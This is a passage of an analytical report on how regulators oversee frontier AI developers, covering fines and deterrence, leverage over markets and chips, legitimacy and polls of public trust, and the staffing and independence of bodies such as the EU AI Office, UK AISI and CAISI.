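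To deter this breach only by raising the fine, the EU would have to set it above €1.5 billion, two and a half times the legal maximum. It would do better to improve its information. If regular testing or a whistleblower channel let the regulator detect three in ten breaches, the expected fine would rise to €36 million and the company would comply.

California's SB 53 probably has to rely more on publicity than on its fines. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. Even if detection were certain, the state would have to prove more than thirty separate violations for the fines to outweigh a gain of $30 million.

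This calculation leaves out a good deal. For example, the fine is rarely the whole penalty, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the Commission also withdrew the AI model from the EU and this cost the company €1 billion, the total penalty would be €1.6 billion. A 2 per cent chance of being caught would then be just enough to deter the company, because 2 per cent of that is €32 million. If the company instead expected a fine of €60 million and no withdrawal, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent.

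Companies also act on their beliefs about *p*, which may be wrong. The manager who decides to skip the tests may have left before the company is fined. Some breaches are mistakes rather than calculated choices. Companies are never tempted by other breaches, because their staff would think them wrong or their customers would leave.

The calculation also leaves out the public's loss, because it compares the fine only with the company's gain. If the untested model led to €50 billion in damage, the fine would cover about 1 per cent of it. Deterrence by fines works best when a company can learn from repeated harms, so it is poorly suited to a harm that could be irreversible the first time it happens. This is the main argument for powers to test and block before release, including the proposed power to block dangerous training.

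Large fines can also discourage companies from telling regulators about their own breaches. A developer that discovers its own breach faces an expected fine of €12 million if it stays silent and up to €600 million if it reports the breach. A regulator can reduce this incentive to stay silent by promising much smaller fines to companies that come forward early.

### Control over markets, chips and computers

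Many countries have few legal powers over AI developers and no frontier developer of their own, so their influence depends mostly on what the companies want from them.

Of the things companies need, regulators most commonly control access to a market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examines when EU rules change products that companies sell elsewhere. This happens when a company decides that selling one compliant version worldwide is cheaper than making a separate version for Europe. It is more likely if the market is large, the rules are stricter than elsewhere, and the regulator is competent enough to make them workable. It is also more likely if customers will keep buying the product when it becomes slightly more expensive or worse, and if separate versions are expensive to make. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected such an effect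 for parts of the AI Act, which was then still a draft without specific rules for general-purpose models.

The cost of separate versions matters most for frontier models. Training a second model just for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule that affects training is likely to change the model everywhere. A rule that requires a filter or a warning label is less likely to affect users elsewhere, because the company can add either one only for European users.

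A company can also respond to regulation by keeping its product out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new models that handle images as well as text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Suppose a developer earns €400 million a year in profit from the EU and €10 million from a small country. It would pay for a €20 million safety test to stay in the EU, but it would rather leave the small country than pay for the same test there. A small country that required the test alone might lose access to the model and gain nothing. If ten such countries recognised one test, the developer would have €100 million in annual profit at stake and a reason to take it.

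Control over market access also gives a government little power over a model that the company never sells. The code-breaking research at Anthropic and OpenAI involved unreleased models, so a threat to close a market would not have directly affected it.

Developers need chips before they have anything to sell. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that computing power is an unusually good point of control because large clusters of chips are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, officials can count them, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms have none of these advantages, since anyone can copy them and send them abroad.

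This concentration gives leverage to some countries that host no leading developer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government requires licences for their export. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. But neither government could easily use this leverage to change how a company tests one model. Refusing to export a machine takes years to reduce the supply of chips, and it affects careful and careless developers alike. It would also provoke the United States, on which both countries depend for their security. The paper itself warns that badly designed controls on computing could harm privacy and concentrate power.

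Cloud companies, which rent out computers in large data centres, could act faster. They know which customers use thousands of chips at once and can cut one off within hours. A country that hosts data centres could require cloud companies to report very large training runs, which would help it check what developers declare. But the biggest cloud companies also invest in frontier developers or train frontier models themselves, so they have mixed motives for reporting. A developer could also move its next training run to a country with no such rule. And once a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train it, in places no cloud company controls.

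The United States has the strongest strategic position because most frontier developers are American. The order against Anthropic cut off customers and researchers around the world who had no say in it. Reddy, writing from India in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, treats American oversight as a question of other countries' access to frontier models. Rival suppliers weaken the American position. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC. A country that loses access to an American model may therefore be able to switch to a Chinese one, though it would then depend on China.

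American control could conflict with European law. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, or if Commerce issued another order like June's, a developer might have to choose between a European fine for refusing the AI Office access to a model and an American penalty for granting it. The Commission could exclude the company from the European market, but the American government could act against its staff, offices and most of its computers.

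## Legitimacy: why a regulator's decisions are accepted

Anthropic obeyed the US order of June 2026 that cut foreign nationals off from two of its models, but it publicly disputed the reasoning. The order raises three questions that may have different answers: whether it was legally valid, whether the people it affected accepted the government's right to give it, and whether they had good reason to.

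*Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008) is mainly about regulators that work across borders without legal powers. Black concentrates on whether a regulator is in fact accepted, both by the people it governs and by those it claims to act for, and leaves open when it deserves to be. Acceptance does not have to come from law. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies timber from well-managed forests, has no legal basis for its standards, yet parts of the forestry industry accept them.

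### Reasons to accept a regulator

People usually defend a regulator on one of four grounds. It may have a democratic mandate, because elected politicians created it and can replace its leaders. It may follow fair procedures, such as hearing both sides and giving reasons. It may get good results, or it may have expertise that others defer to. Black instead groups results and expertise together as claims about performance, and adds claims about whether the regulator's goals are just. For example, two people could agree that the EU's AI Office is competent and fair and still disagree about whether it should be promoting AI adoption.

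People can also accept a regulator for less principled reasons. Black distinguishes pragmatic acceptance, where people think a regulator serves their interests, from moral acceptance, where they think its goals or methods are right, and cognitive acceptance, where they can hardly imagine doing without it. A developer that lets UK AISI test its models because the institute finds bugs for free accepts it pragmatically, and may stop when the tests become inconvenient. Pragmatic acceptance is the least durable of the three, and cognitive acceptance is the most durable. But people rarely examine what they take for granted, so long-standing acceptance is poor evidence that a regulator deserves to be accepted.

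### A company, an evaluator and a minister

Frontier developers write their own safety policies, which describe the tests they will run and the results that would make them hold a model back. A company is legally entitled to set such rules for its staff, but it has a much weaker claim to decide what risks everyone else should bear. Rost rates voluntary commitments as "failing" on legitimacy because the companies define the risks, choose the criteria and judge their own performance. Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers thought weakened it, and no outside body could demand a justification.

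Many Americans are also suspicious of AI companies' motives. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies have proposed. Forty-three per cent thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were mainly designed to protect the public.

No law appoints METR, the private evaluator, but developers and researchers take its results seriously because they respect its methods. That respect extends only to some roles. Black cites ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, which the law professor Michael Froomkin considered legitimate as a technical coordinator but not as a maker of broader policy. Likewise, few people would question METR's right to report that the imagined hacking model outperforms most professionals, but the developer and the public could reasonably question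 its right to forbid the model's release.

Suppose a minister blocks the model because an adviser has misread a test result. Parliament gave her the power and voters can remove her government, so the order is valid and has a democratic mandate. It is also a mistake, and the developer's engineers will probably notice. The company should still obey while it appeals, because companies that obey only the orders they agree with are not being regulated. If she repeatedly ignored good evidence, however, her mandate would become a weaker reason to defer to her judgement.

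Outsiders cannot tell whether the June order rested on poor advice unless they see the government's reasons. Publishing them would help people distinguish a mistake from a sound decision they dislike.

### UK AISI's new name

British ministers created UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, without an act of Parliament. Its standing rests on its expertise and results, and to some extent on the democratic authority of ministers, who answer to Parliament. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and concentrated its work on risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

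The main criticisms Rost records are that leaving out bias, discrimination and wider social harms raised the question of whose concerns the institute serves, and that groups campaigning on those harms lost a way to influence it. A jobseeker rejected by a biased hiring tool is as much a member of the public as a bank customer robbed by a hacker. Rost rates the institute's legitimacy as "strained", judging what it deserves rather than measuring what people think.

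The change can be defended. Britain's equality and data-protection regulators already have powers over some biased products, and a small body may do better work with a narrower task. Developers also continued to give the institute access, so it did not visibly lose acceptance among the companies it tests. The public remained interested in having such a body. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* reports that 78 per cent of British adults, in a December 2025 survey of 2,911, wanted the institute, "or similar", to have real powers to make AI systems safe. Because of its wording, the question is a better measure of support for a strong regulator than of trust in this institute.

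Perhaps the most lasting harm is that the episode showed how easily a government can redraw the institute's remit. Campaigners and developers now have to treat its priorities as provisional. A statute would make them harder to change, and there was a democratic mandate for legislation on the most powerful models, because the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies that build them, as Parker (2025) points out in *Great (public) expectations*. But in December 2025 the technology minister effectively ruled out an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future, according to Hersey (2025) in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates*. A day later the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a poll in which 89 per cent supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. In the same poll, TechRound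 reports, 84 per cent feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

### Winning one audience and losing another

In Black's account, regulators can seek acceptance by doing what an audience asks, concentrating on the audiences likely to support them, or trying to change what people expect. They can also associate themselves with a body that people already respect, although they often have to give something up in return. The Financial Action Task Force, which writes international standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the IMF to help enforce them. Neither would accept its practice of blacklisting countries, so the Task Force stopped.

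A regulator that enlists an actor's help therefore also needs that actor to accept its legitimacy. UK AISI has to keep the confidence of developers as well as the public, and an embarrassing finding about a cooperative company could put developers' confidence at risk.

Trying to please everyone can also fail. ICANN changed its membership, structure and procedures several times, partly to satisfy different critics. Black cites the political scientist Jonathan Koppell's conclusion that it ended up with little legitimacy with anyone. An AI agency could have the same problem if it promised speed to developers, full consultation to campaigners and secrecy to the security services.

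### Whether legitimacy is a resource

Black's 2003 list counts legitimacy among a regulator's resources. The first reason to do so is that resistance limits how many decisions a regulator can make. Suppose an agency has ten lawyers and each court challenge occupies two of them for a year, so it can defend five decisions a year. It can then make fifty decisions a year if companies challenge one in ten, but only ten if they challenge half. Companies challenge decisions for many reasons, including money, but Black cites research showing that people's responses to regulation depend significantly on whether they think the regulator is legitimate.

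Acceptance also brings a regulator help that it could not easily compel. An engineer is more likely to report a hidden test result to an agency that she expects to handle it fairly, and a company is more likely to report a near miss voluntarily. Acceptance may also protect the regulator's budget, because politicians risk more criticism when they cut a body that people value. There is less evidence for this in AI. Support from a company that a public body tests, such as OpenAI's support for CAISI, may also make others trust that body less.

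Legitimacy in the sense of justified acceptance is a standard by which people judge regulators, so a regulator cannot own it in the way it owns computers. Better publicity cannot make an agency deserve acceptance. Actual acceptance is more like a good credit record. It consists of other people's beliefs, and they can withdraw it, but while it lasts the regulator can do things that would otherwise be harder. Strategic position depends on other people in much the same way.

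The objection does identify a danger, because an agency that thinks of acceptance only as a resource may try to increase it without deserving it. For instance, it may fine unpopular companies over small breaches while neglecting an obscure but serious risk. A poll can help predict how much resistance a regulator will meet, but it cannot show whether that resistance would be justified.

### Whom Americans trust

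Pollsters have asked Americans in several ways whom they trust to oversee AI, and the answers vary a good deal. The table compares surveys by Pew Research Center (2026), Anthropic (2026), Fathom (2025) and Verasight. Anthropic used the polling company YouGov, and Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Government | Companies | Independent experts |
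|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 | Confidence in the government to "regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" and in companies to develop and use it "responsibly" | 25% had at least "some" | 33% had at least "some" | Not asked |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 51,993 | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 20% | 15% | 43% |
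| Fathom, August–September 2025 | 2,036 | Trust to govern AI | 35% | 50% | 56% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 | "Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) | Not offered |

Trust in companies ranges from 14 to 50 per cent, a gap far too wide for sampling error to explain. Anthropic asked about "AI companies" and Fathom reported on "tech companies", so respondents may have had different firms in mind. Both organisations also have a stake in the subject. Respondents trusted independent experts most in both surveys that included them, but "independent experts" is a flattering description. People might trust a real institute less, because it has a funder, a director and a history.

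Verasight asked its question within days of the order against Anthropic. Fifty-six per cent of respondents said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, so neither side had persuaded most of the public.

The wording of a question can affect how much trust a poll finds, even when the pollster is the same. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that 44 per cent of 3,605 Americans surveyed in March 2025 trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked instead about confidence in the US government, 29 per cent had at least "some" in August 2024 and 25 per cent did in February 2026. Because the higher figure dates from between the two lower ones, the wording probably explains most of the difference.

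Trust also depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 per cent between surveys taken before and after President Trump returned to office, while the Republican share fell from 70 to 61 per cent. An American AI agency could therefore lose much of one party's trust after an election, even if it had not yet made any decisions.

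Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 who they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose one of the arrangements offered, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some respondents may have distrusted every option. The question is also about running AI systems, so the answers are only indirect evidence of who people think should regulate them.

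### Rules written by other people

Many countries that host no frontier developer also had no part in writing the international rules on AI. Schwab and colleagues record that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members. None came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland. Cameroon and Ghana joined the negotiating committee as observers only in 2025, after it had finished the text.

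Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, whose work Schwab and colleagues summarise, document how international AI governance sidelines the priorities of the "Global Majority", a term for most of the world's people, who live outside the rich West. The democratic case for including their countries is that people who bear a risk should have a say in how it is controlled. The practical case is that drafters overlook problems they do not have. For example, a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hausa. Many governments care at least as much about getting a fair share of AI's benefits as about its dangers, so they may see a treaty that covers only the dangers as serving other countries' priorities.

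A defender of the convention can reply that it binds only the countries that consent to join. Larger negotiations are also slower, and including a government does not guarantee that its citizens' views are represented. The argument from consent is weaker for rules that spread through markets. A hospital in Nairobi has to use whatever version of a model the developer built to comply with EU or US rules, although Kenya consented to neither.

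Global polling suggests that acceptance of AI regulation depends partly on who regulates. In early 2025 Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States, as well as an American sample. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. The two countries that build most of the leading models were therefore trusted less than the EU to regulate them. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that slightly more people, a median of 55 per cent, trusted their own country. These answers partly reflect general feelings about each power. In India 89 per cent trusted their country to regulate AI, although only 14 per cent had heard a lot about the technology.

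Black's 2008 article helps explain why excluded countries often stay excluded. She suggests that a regulator is more likely to ignore a group when it does not depend on the group, when the two have different aims, when meeting the group's demands would limit the regulator's freedom, or when the group cannot put pressure on it. She used these conditions to explain why the Basel Committee had refused to admit India and China. The committee admitted both in 2009. Their case for a seat had changed little, but the financial crisis had led the G20 governments to press such bodies to review their membership.

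### When expertise and legitimacy pull apart

Regulated companies often want technical experts, or people from their own industry, to make a regulator's decisions. Campaign groups and the wider public want a broader range of people. Black considers these demands hard to reconcile, because giving a seat to one side denies it to the other. The Forest Stewardship Council divides its members into social, environmental and economic chambers and balances their votes. This gives each side some protection, but they still have to settle their disagreements.

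Who an AI regulator hires can affect whether its decisions are accepted. An engineer who once worked for a frontier developer may be the best person to test its next model. Her past job may lead the company's staff to respect her findings and campaigners to distrust them. She may also have sound evidence that she cannot publish without helping criminals, so a correct decision looks arbitrary to people who cannot see that evidence.

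Expertise also settles only part of the question. Suppose two evaluators agree that releasing the imagined hacking model carries a 2 per cent chance of an attack that shuts down a hospital, and that it would help thousands of companies repair their networks. They may still disagree about whether to release it because they differ on how much risk is worth taking, and neither has a better claim to decide that than a nurse at the hospital.

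Americans seem open to letting experts test AI systems and governments make the decisions. In a Gallup survey from September 2025, listed by the campaign group Public Citizen, 72 per cent said that independent experts should conduct safety tests. When Verasight asked about safety disputes in general, 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say, while 15 per cent favoured the companies, saying they understand the technology better. When asked about a system found to pose a risk, 81 per cent supported letting the federal government block it, but that question offered no "not sure" option, which probably raised the figure.

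The division is less clear in practice, because whoever chooses the tests decides which harms the government will have evidence about. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, removed bias from UK AISI's remit. If its engineers had instead never tested for bias because they found hacking more interesting, the government would have lacked the same evidence, but perhaps nobody outside the institute would have known there was a choice to challenge.

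## Organisational strength: staff, money, procedure and independence

Organisational capacity, the last resource on Black's list, is the ability to turn the other resources into timely decisions that treat similar companies alike. An agency with good engineers, strong legal powers and public trust can still fail to finish its report on a model before the model goes on sale.

Suppose the developer of the imagined hacking model tells an agency that it will release the model in thirty days. The agency's lawyers take five days to agree the terms of access, and its purchasing office then takes twenty to rent computers. The engineers test for fifteen days and the director takes ten to approve the report, which arrives on day 50. If the agency hired more engineers and cut testing to ten days, the report would still not arrive until day 45. A standing contract for computers would bring it forward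 to day 30.

A regulator also needs organisation to treat developers consistently. If two teams test rival developers' models and one team spends half as much on computing, the model it tests may pass a test that the other model failed. The developer of the failed model would then have a fair complaint and perhaps a good case in court. Written test procedures and a manager who compares the teams' work prevent most of these inconsistencies.

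An agency needs reliable funding, enough staff, stable leadership, workable procedures and good coordination with other bodies. It also needs enough independence that nobody can improperly dictate its findings.

### Counting the AI Office's staff

Published headcounts for the EU's AI Office range from 36 to more than 140, mostly because they count different things. In May 2024 the Commission expected the whole office to have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). In *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), Voss, a member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 people that December, of whom about 30 were working on the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people on the Act within a year. The whole office has since passed 140, as Virkkunen told the Parliament in 2026.

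That total includes people who do no enforcement. The European Commission lists six units in the office, including one for "Excellence in AI and Robotics". The figure of 36 covers only the unit that evaluates advanced models. Stan (2026) reported it in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, five days before the Commission's powers began. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen had said that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Vacancies or temporary staff might explain the difference.

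In November 2025 the office planned to hire another 53 people, some of them to run a regulatory sandbox, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that 38 additional people would begin monitoring AI companies. If all 38 joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 staff, but some may well work on other parts of the Act.

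An open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts urges the Commission to go much further and have 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech report. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, also recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models. That recommendation covers only part of the office, which already has more than 140 people in total.

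The evaluation unit would need a net gain of 31 people a year to grow from 36 to 160 in about four years. The whole office added about 55 people in the roughly 18 months after Voss's count, or about 37 a year. The unit alone would therefore have to grow almost as fast as the entire office did, every year until 2030. This seems possible if the Commission gives the unit priority, but unlikely if it leaves recruitment as it is.

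AI Founders expects so small a team to enforce the rules selectively, mainly in response to complaints. It is probably right about selectivity but not about complaints. The AI Office sent its first general requests to more than thirty companies without waiting for complaints, because sending letters takes little work. Checking whether the replies are true takes much more, so the office will have to choose which ones to pursue. Lawfare compares the office with a better-staffed team in the Commission that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team also had members with years of experience in competition cases, so it already knew how to build a case.

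### What the money pays for

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That implies a UK AISI budget of about $80 million, which is consistent with the £66 million a year the institute reported on its website in 2025. The institute also reported having more than 100 technical staff.

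If a technical employee costs $200,000 a year with benefits, CAISI's entire budget would pay for fifty of them and leave nothing for computers. The comparison with Britain understates what the American government could spend on testing, because the National Security Agency and other bodies also have evaluators. Even so, the United States, which hosts most frontier developers, gives its main civilian testing body far less money than Britain gives its equivalent.

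Another common comparison mixes different kinds of funding. UK AISI began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The £100 million was a starting sum, so comparing it with CAISSI's annual allocation would exaggerate the gap.

The size of a budget also doesn't show how long it will last. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, his memo projected savings of $300 million a year and claimed that the change would make the forces more efficient. The staffing figures count posts rather than people, and staffing later partly recovered. But an office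 that loses its contractors in a week also loses their knowledge of the tests they were running.

A budget fixed for several years could protect an AI testing body from yearly votes on its funding, and would also let it offer permanent jobs and sign longer contracts for computing. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. Fees can grow with the work and do not depend on a yearly vote, but they are risky in such a concentrated industry. If five developers paid equal shares, the agency would lose a fifth of its fee income if one left. The law would also have to set the fee, so that no company could threaten to withhold it after an unwelcome finding.

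### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI had three heads in 2026, the last of whom held another job at the same time. Collin Burns became director in April and left within a week. He had to leave because he had worked at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration, according to a Washington Post report cited by 张 in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

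His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Stanciuc (2026) reported Fall's departure on 21 July in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Neither Fall nor the government gave a reason at the time. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman still held both jobs in early November.

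Meanwhile the government was making large decisions about AI without the centre. The centre had no key role in the June order that took Anthropic's models off the market, as 张 points out, although its parent department issued the order. In July the White House set up "Gold Eagle", a programme to share information about software vulnerabilities. The White House named the Department of Commerce and many other agencies as participants but did not mention the centre.

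By August the centre had also stopped publishing its safety findings, so outsiders lost their best evidence of what it was testing and how well.

In October the White House moved to take closer control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's dismissal. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

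The arrangement still appeared to be informal in November. A formal transfer would normally produce a document setting out who can give the centre instructions and about what. Without one, an evaluator who receives a request from the White House may not know whether she is allowed to refuse it.

### Lost independence or greater influence

Some political direction is proper. An elected government may set its testers' budget, direct them to concentrate on chemical weapons, or replace a director who manages badly. It should not dictate their findings or stop a test halfway through to protect a favoured company. Decisions about secrecy are harder to classify. A government may have a good reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but it can use the same reason as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result.

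On the pessimistic reading, CAISI has lost the independence that made its findings valuable. If the reported reason for Burns's departure is right, the administration removed him as director because he had worked at Anthropic, and evaluators who also once worked there may fear the same treatment. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, and without published evaluations, outsiders could not tell if it did.

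On an optimistic reading, CAISI has little to lose from moving closer to the people who make major AI decisions, since nobody consulted it about the largest one of the summer. Reuters notes that it has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and its advice could carry more weight if its officials worked beside those in charge of the framework. The move might also bring it more money.

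These readings are compatible, since an adviser can gain influence by giving up independence. A president's science adviser works this way and can still be useful. But a regulator also has to convince companies, courts and foreign governments of its findings, and they cannot hear private advice.

The evidence so far favours the pessimistic reading but is not conclusive. The centre has lost a permanent director and its published evaluations, and no decision yet shows that it has gained influence. Its closeness to power did not help it in June, when its own department issued the order. The office that Cairncross leads also has a poor record on openness. In September the administration agreed to hand over documents about its testing framework to settle a freedom-of-information lawsuit, but the office later refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration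 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

However, nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding. The centre may have stopped publishing because experienced staff left or because more of its work became classified. If it published an evaluation that embarrassed a company close to the president, or publicly disagreed with a White House decision, that would be strong evidence that it had kept its independence.

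The AI Office has no formal independence either. It is part of the European Commission, whose members decide trade and industrial policy as well as AI fines. A commissioner negotiating with Washington might want to delay a case against an American developer by a few months. The EU's courts can review a fine, but they offer much less protection if the Commission never opens an investigation.

### Empty posts and a council that stopped meeting

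The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has documented weak organisation in a Pentagon body that oversees the armed forces' own use of AI. The body does not regulate companies. Its Responsible AI programme is meant to ensure that military AI systems are safe and trustworthy.

The Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to GAO findings reported by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The Pentagon had 378 uses of AI at that time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, or 126 for each person in post. With all ten posts filled, the figure would have been about 38. The military services and other parts of the department carry out most of the programme, so the office does not have to review every use itself, but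 they look to it for guidance and tools.

They were also supposed to help one another through a council, which had existed since 2021 to let them discuss problems with Responsible AI. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the GAO's work, records that during this gap officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Air Force, for example, was building its own system for governing AI and had trouble finding out what others were doing.

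The council could lapse so easily partly because it has no charter, and so no written rules on who must attend or how often it meets. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon write these rules and address its staffing needs, and the Pentagon agreed. Writing the rules costs almost nothing. Had they existed, someone would have had to explain why the council was not meeting, though the rules alone would not have made busy officials attend.

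The office has also moved down the hierarchy. Its parent organisation used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-in-command, but since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. The parent organisation had itself replaced a centre that the Pentagon closed in 2022. Even a sensible reorganisation slows work while staff learn who approves what. In January 2026 the department also adopted a strategy to develop AI faster, which adds to the oversight office's work.

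Slow procedure affects the EU too. The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum, through which companies, researchers and civil society groups can advise the Commission. Applications closed in September 2025, and in April 2026 a group of organisations complained to the head of the AI Office that the forum still did not exist (Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*).

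Some delays are useful. When the Commission gives a company time to answer its preliminary findings, the Commission may discover its own mistakes, and its decision is more likely to survive in court. The seven months without an advisory body brought no comparable benefit, and they came while the office was preparing to use its new powers.

### How many people an AI regulator needs

Stein and colleagues tried to estimate how many staff a public body would need to audit advanced AI. They studied nine systems of oversight, eight in the United States and one in the EU. For seven, they estimated how many officials did audit work, divided that number by the industry's revenue and scaled the result to an American AI industry worth $25 billion a year. They left out oversight of defence contractors' cybersecurity, because they could not count the officials involved, and the EU's oversight of online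 platforms.

| What the public body oversees | Staff on audit work | Staff per $1 billion of revenue | Staff scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 28.9 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 13.6 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 6.5 | 100–200 |
| Telecoms devices | Under 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |
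| Credit ratings | 30 | 0.2 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | About 0 | Under 30 |

Public bodies tend to have more staff where the possible harm is severe, the facts are costly to check and a few companies dominate the market. Stein and colleagues think advanced AI may resemble nuclear power and aviation in these respects. They give an initial, rough estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States may need hundreds of people for auditing if the public body runs the most critical tests itself rather than leaving them to private firms.

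In aviation, about 1,822 officials did audit work on an industry with an estimated $63 billion in revenue, or 28.9 officials per billion dollars. Applying that ratio to $25 billion in AI revenue gives 723 officials. If AI revenue rose to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give 2,892 officials and the medical device ratio would give 654.

The higher number could easily be wrong. If developers quadrupled their revenue by selling the same models to four times as many customers, the regulator would have more misuse to watch for but no more models to test. If they then halved their prices and sold the same amount, revenue and the recommended staff would both fall by half, although nothing had become safer. A dangerous model that a company uses only for its own research brings in no sales revenue, so the formula provides no staff to oversee it.

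The estimate also depends heavily on which revenue the number of officials is divided by. For nuclear plants, Stein and colleagues used the market for cybersecurity products, about $0.36 billion, instead of the plants' electricity sales. Their appendix lists 36 officials for this case, which would give 100 per billion dollars rather than the 66.7 in the table, and 2,500 officials when scaled. If the plants sold $40 billion of electricity, dividing by those sales would give a scaled figure of about 23. The method cannot settle an agency's budget when the choice of revenue changes the result this much.

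Existing staff numbers are also a doubtful target, because Stein and colleagues describe how these agencies work without measuring how well. The US Federal Aviation Administration had many more inspectors than any AI agency has, and it still certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

#### Counting the work instead

An estimate based on the work itself is more informative, and the same paper supplies the ingredients. For a model that poses serious risks, it lists four demanding kinds of evaluation:

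- experts trying to draw out dangerous knowledge;
- tests of dangerous abilities and tendencies, such as deception;
- studies of how people use the model;
- studies of its wider effects on society.

Each of the four evaluations would take 10 to 100 people for a month, so one model would need 40 to 400 person-months. If twenty such models or major updates appeared in a year, the work would occupy 67 to 667 people full-time. Adding up the extremes exaggerates the range, because the four evaluations are unlikely to all need the fewest people or all need the most, but the uncertainty is still large.

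This supports "hundreds" as a reasonable guess without relying on revenue. It also suggests that the 36 people in the EU's evaluation unit, who have 432 person-months a year, could cover between one and eleven models a year if they did nothing else. But they also have to read reports, answer companies and help prepare legal cases.

The estimates date from the first half of 2024. Since then, AI tools have become able to do some of the testing, which saves labour, but evaluators also have to test agents over much longer tasks, which takes more work. An agency could refine the estimates by recording how long each evaluation takes, and then base its staffing requests on those records.

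Demand will also be uneven, since several developers may release models in the same month. If a full test takes six weeks and three models arrive together, an agency with staff for one test at a time will finish the last of them after eighteen weeks. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping some spare capacity, which can look like waste to a finance ministry, or a pool of accredited outside experts whom the agency can call on under an existing agreement.

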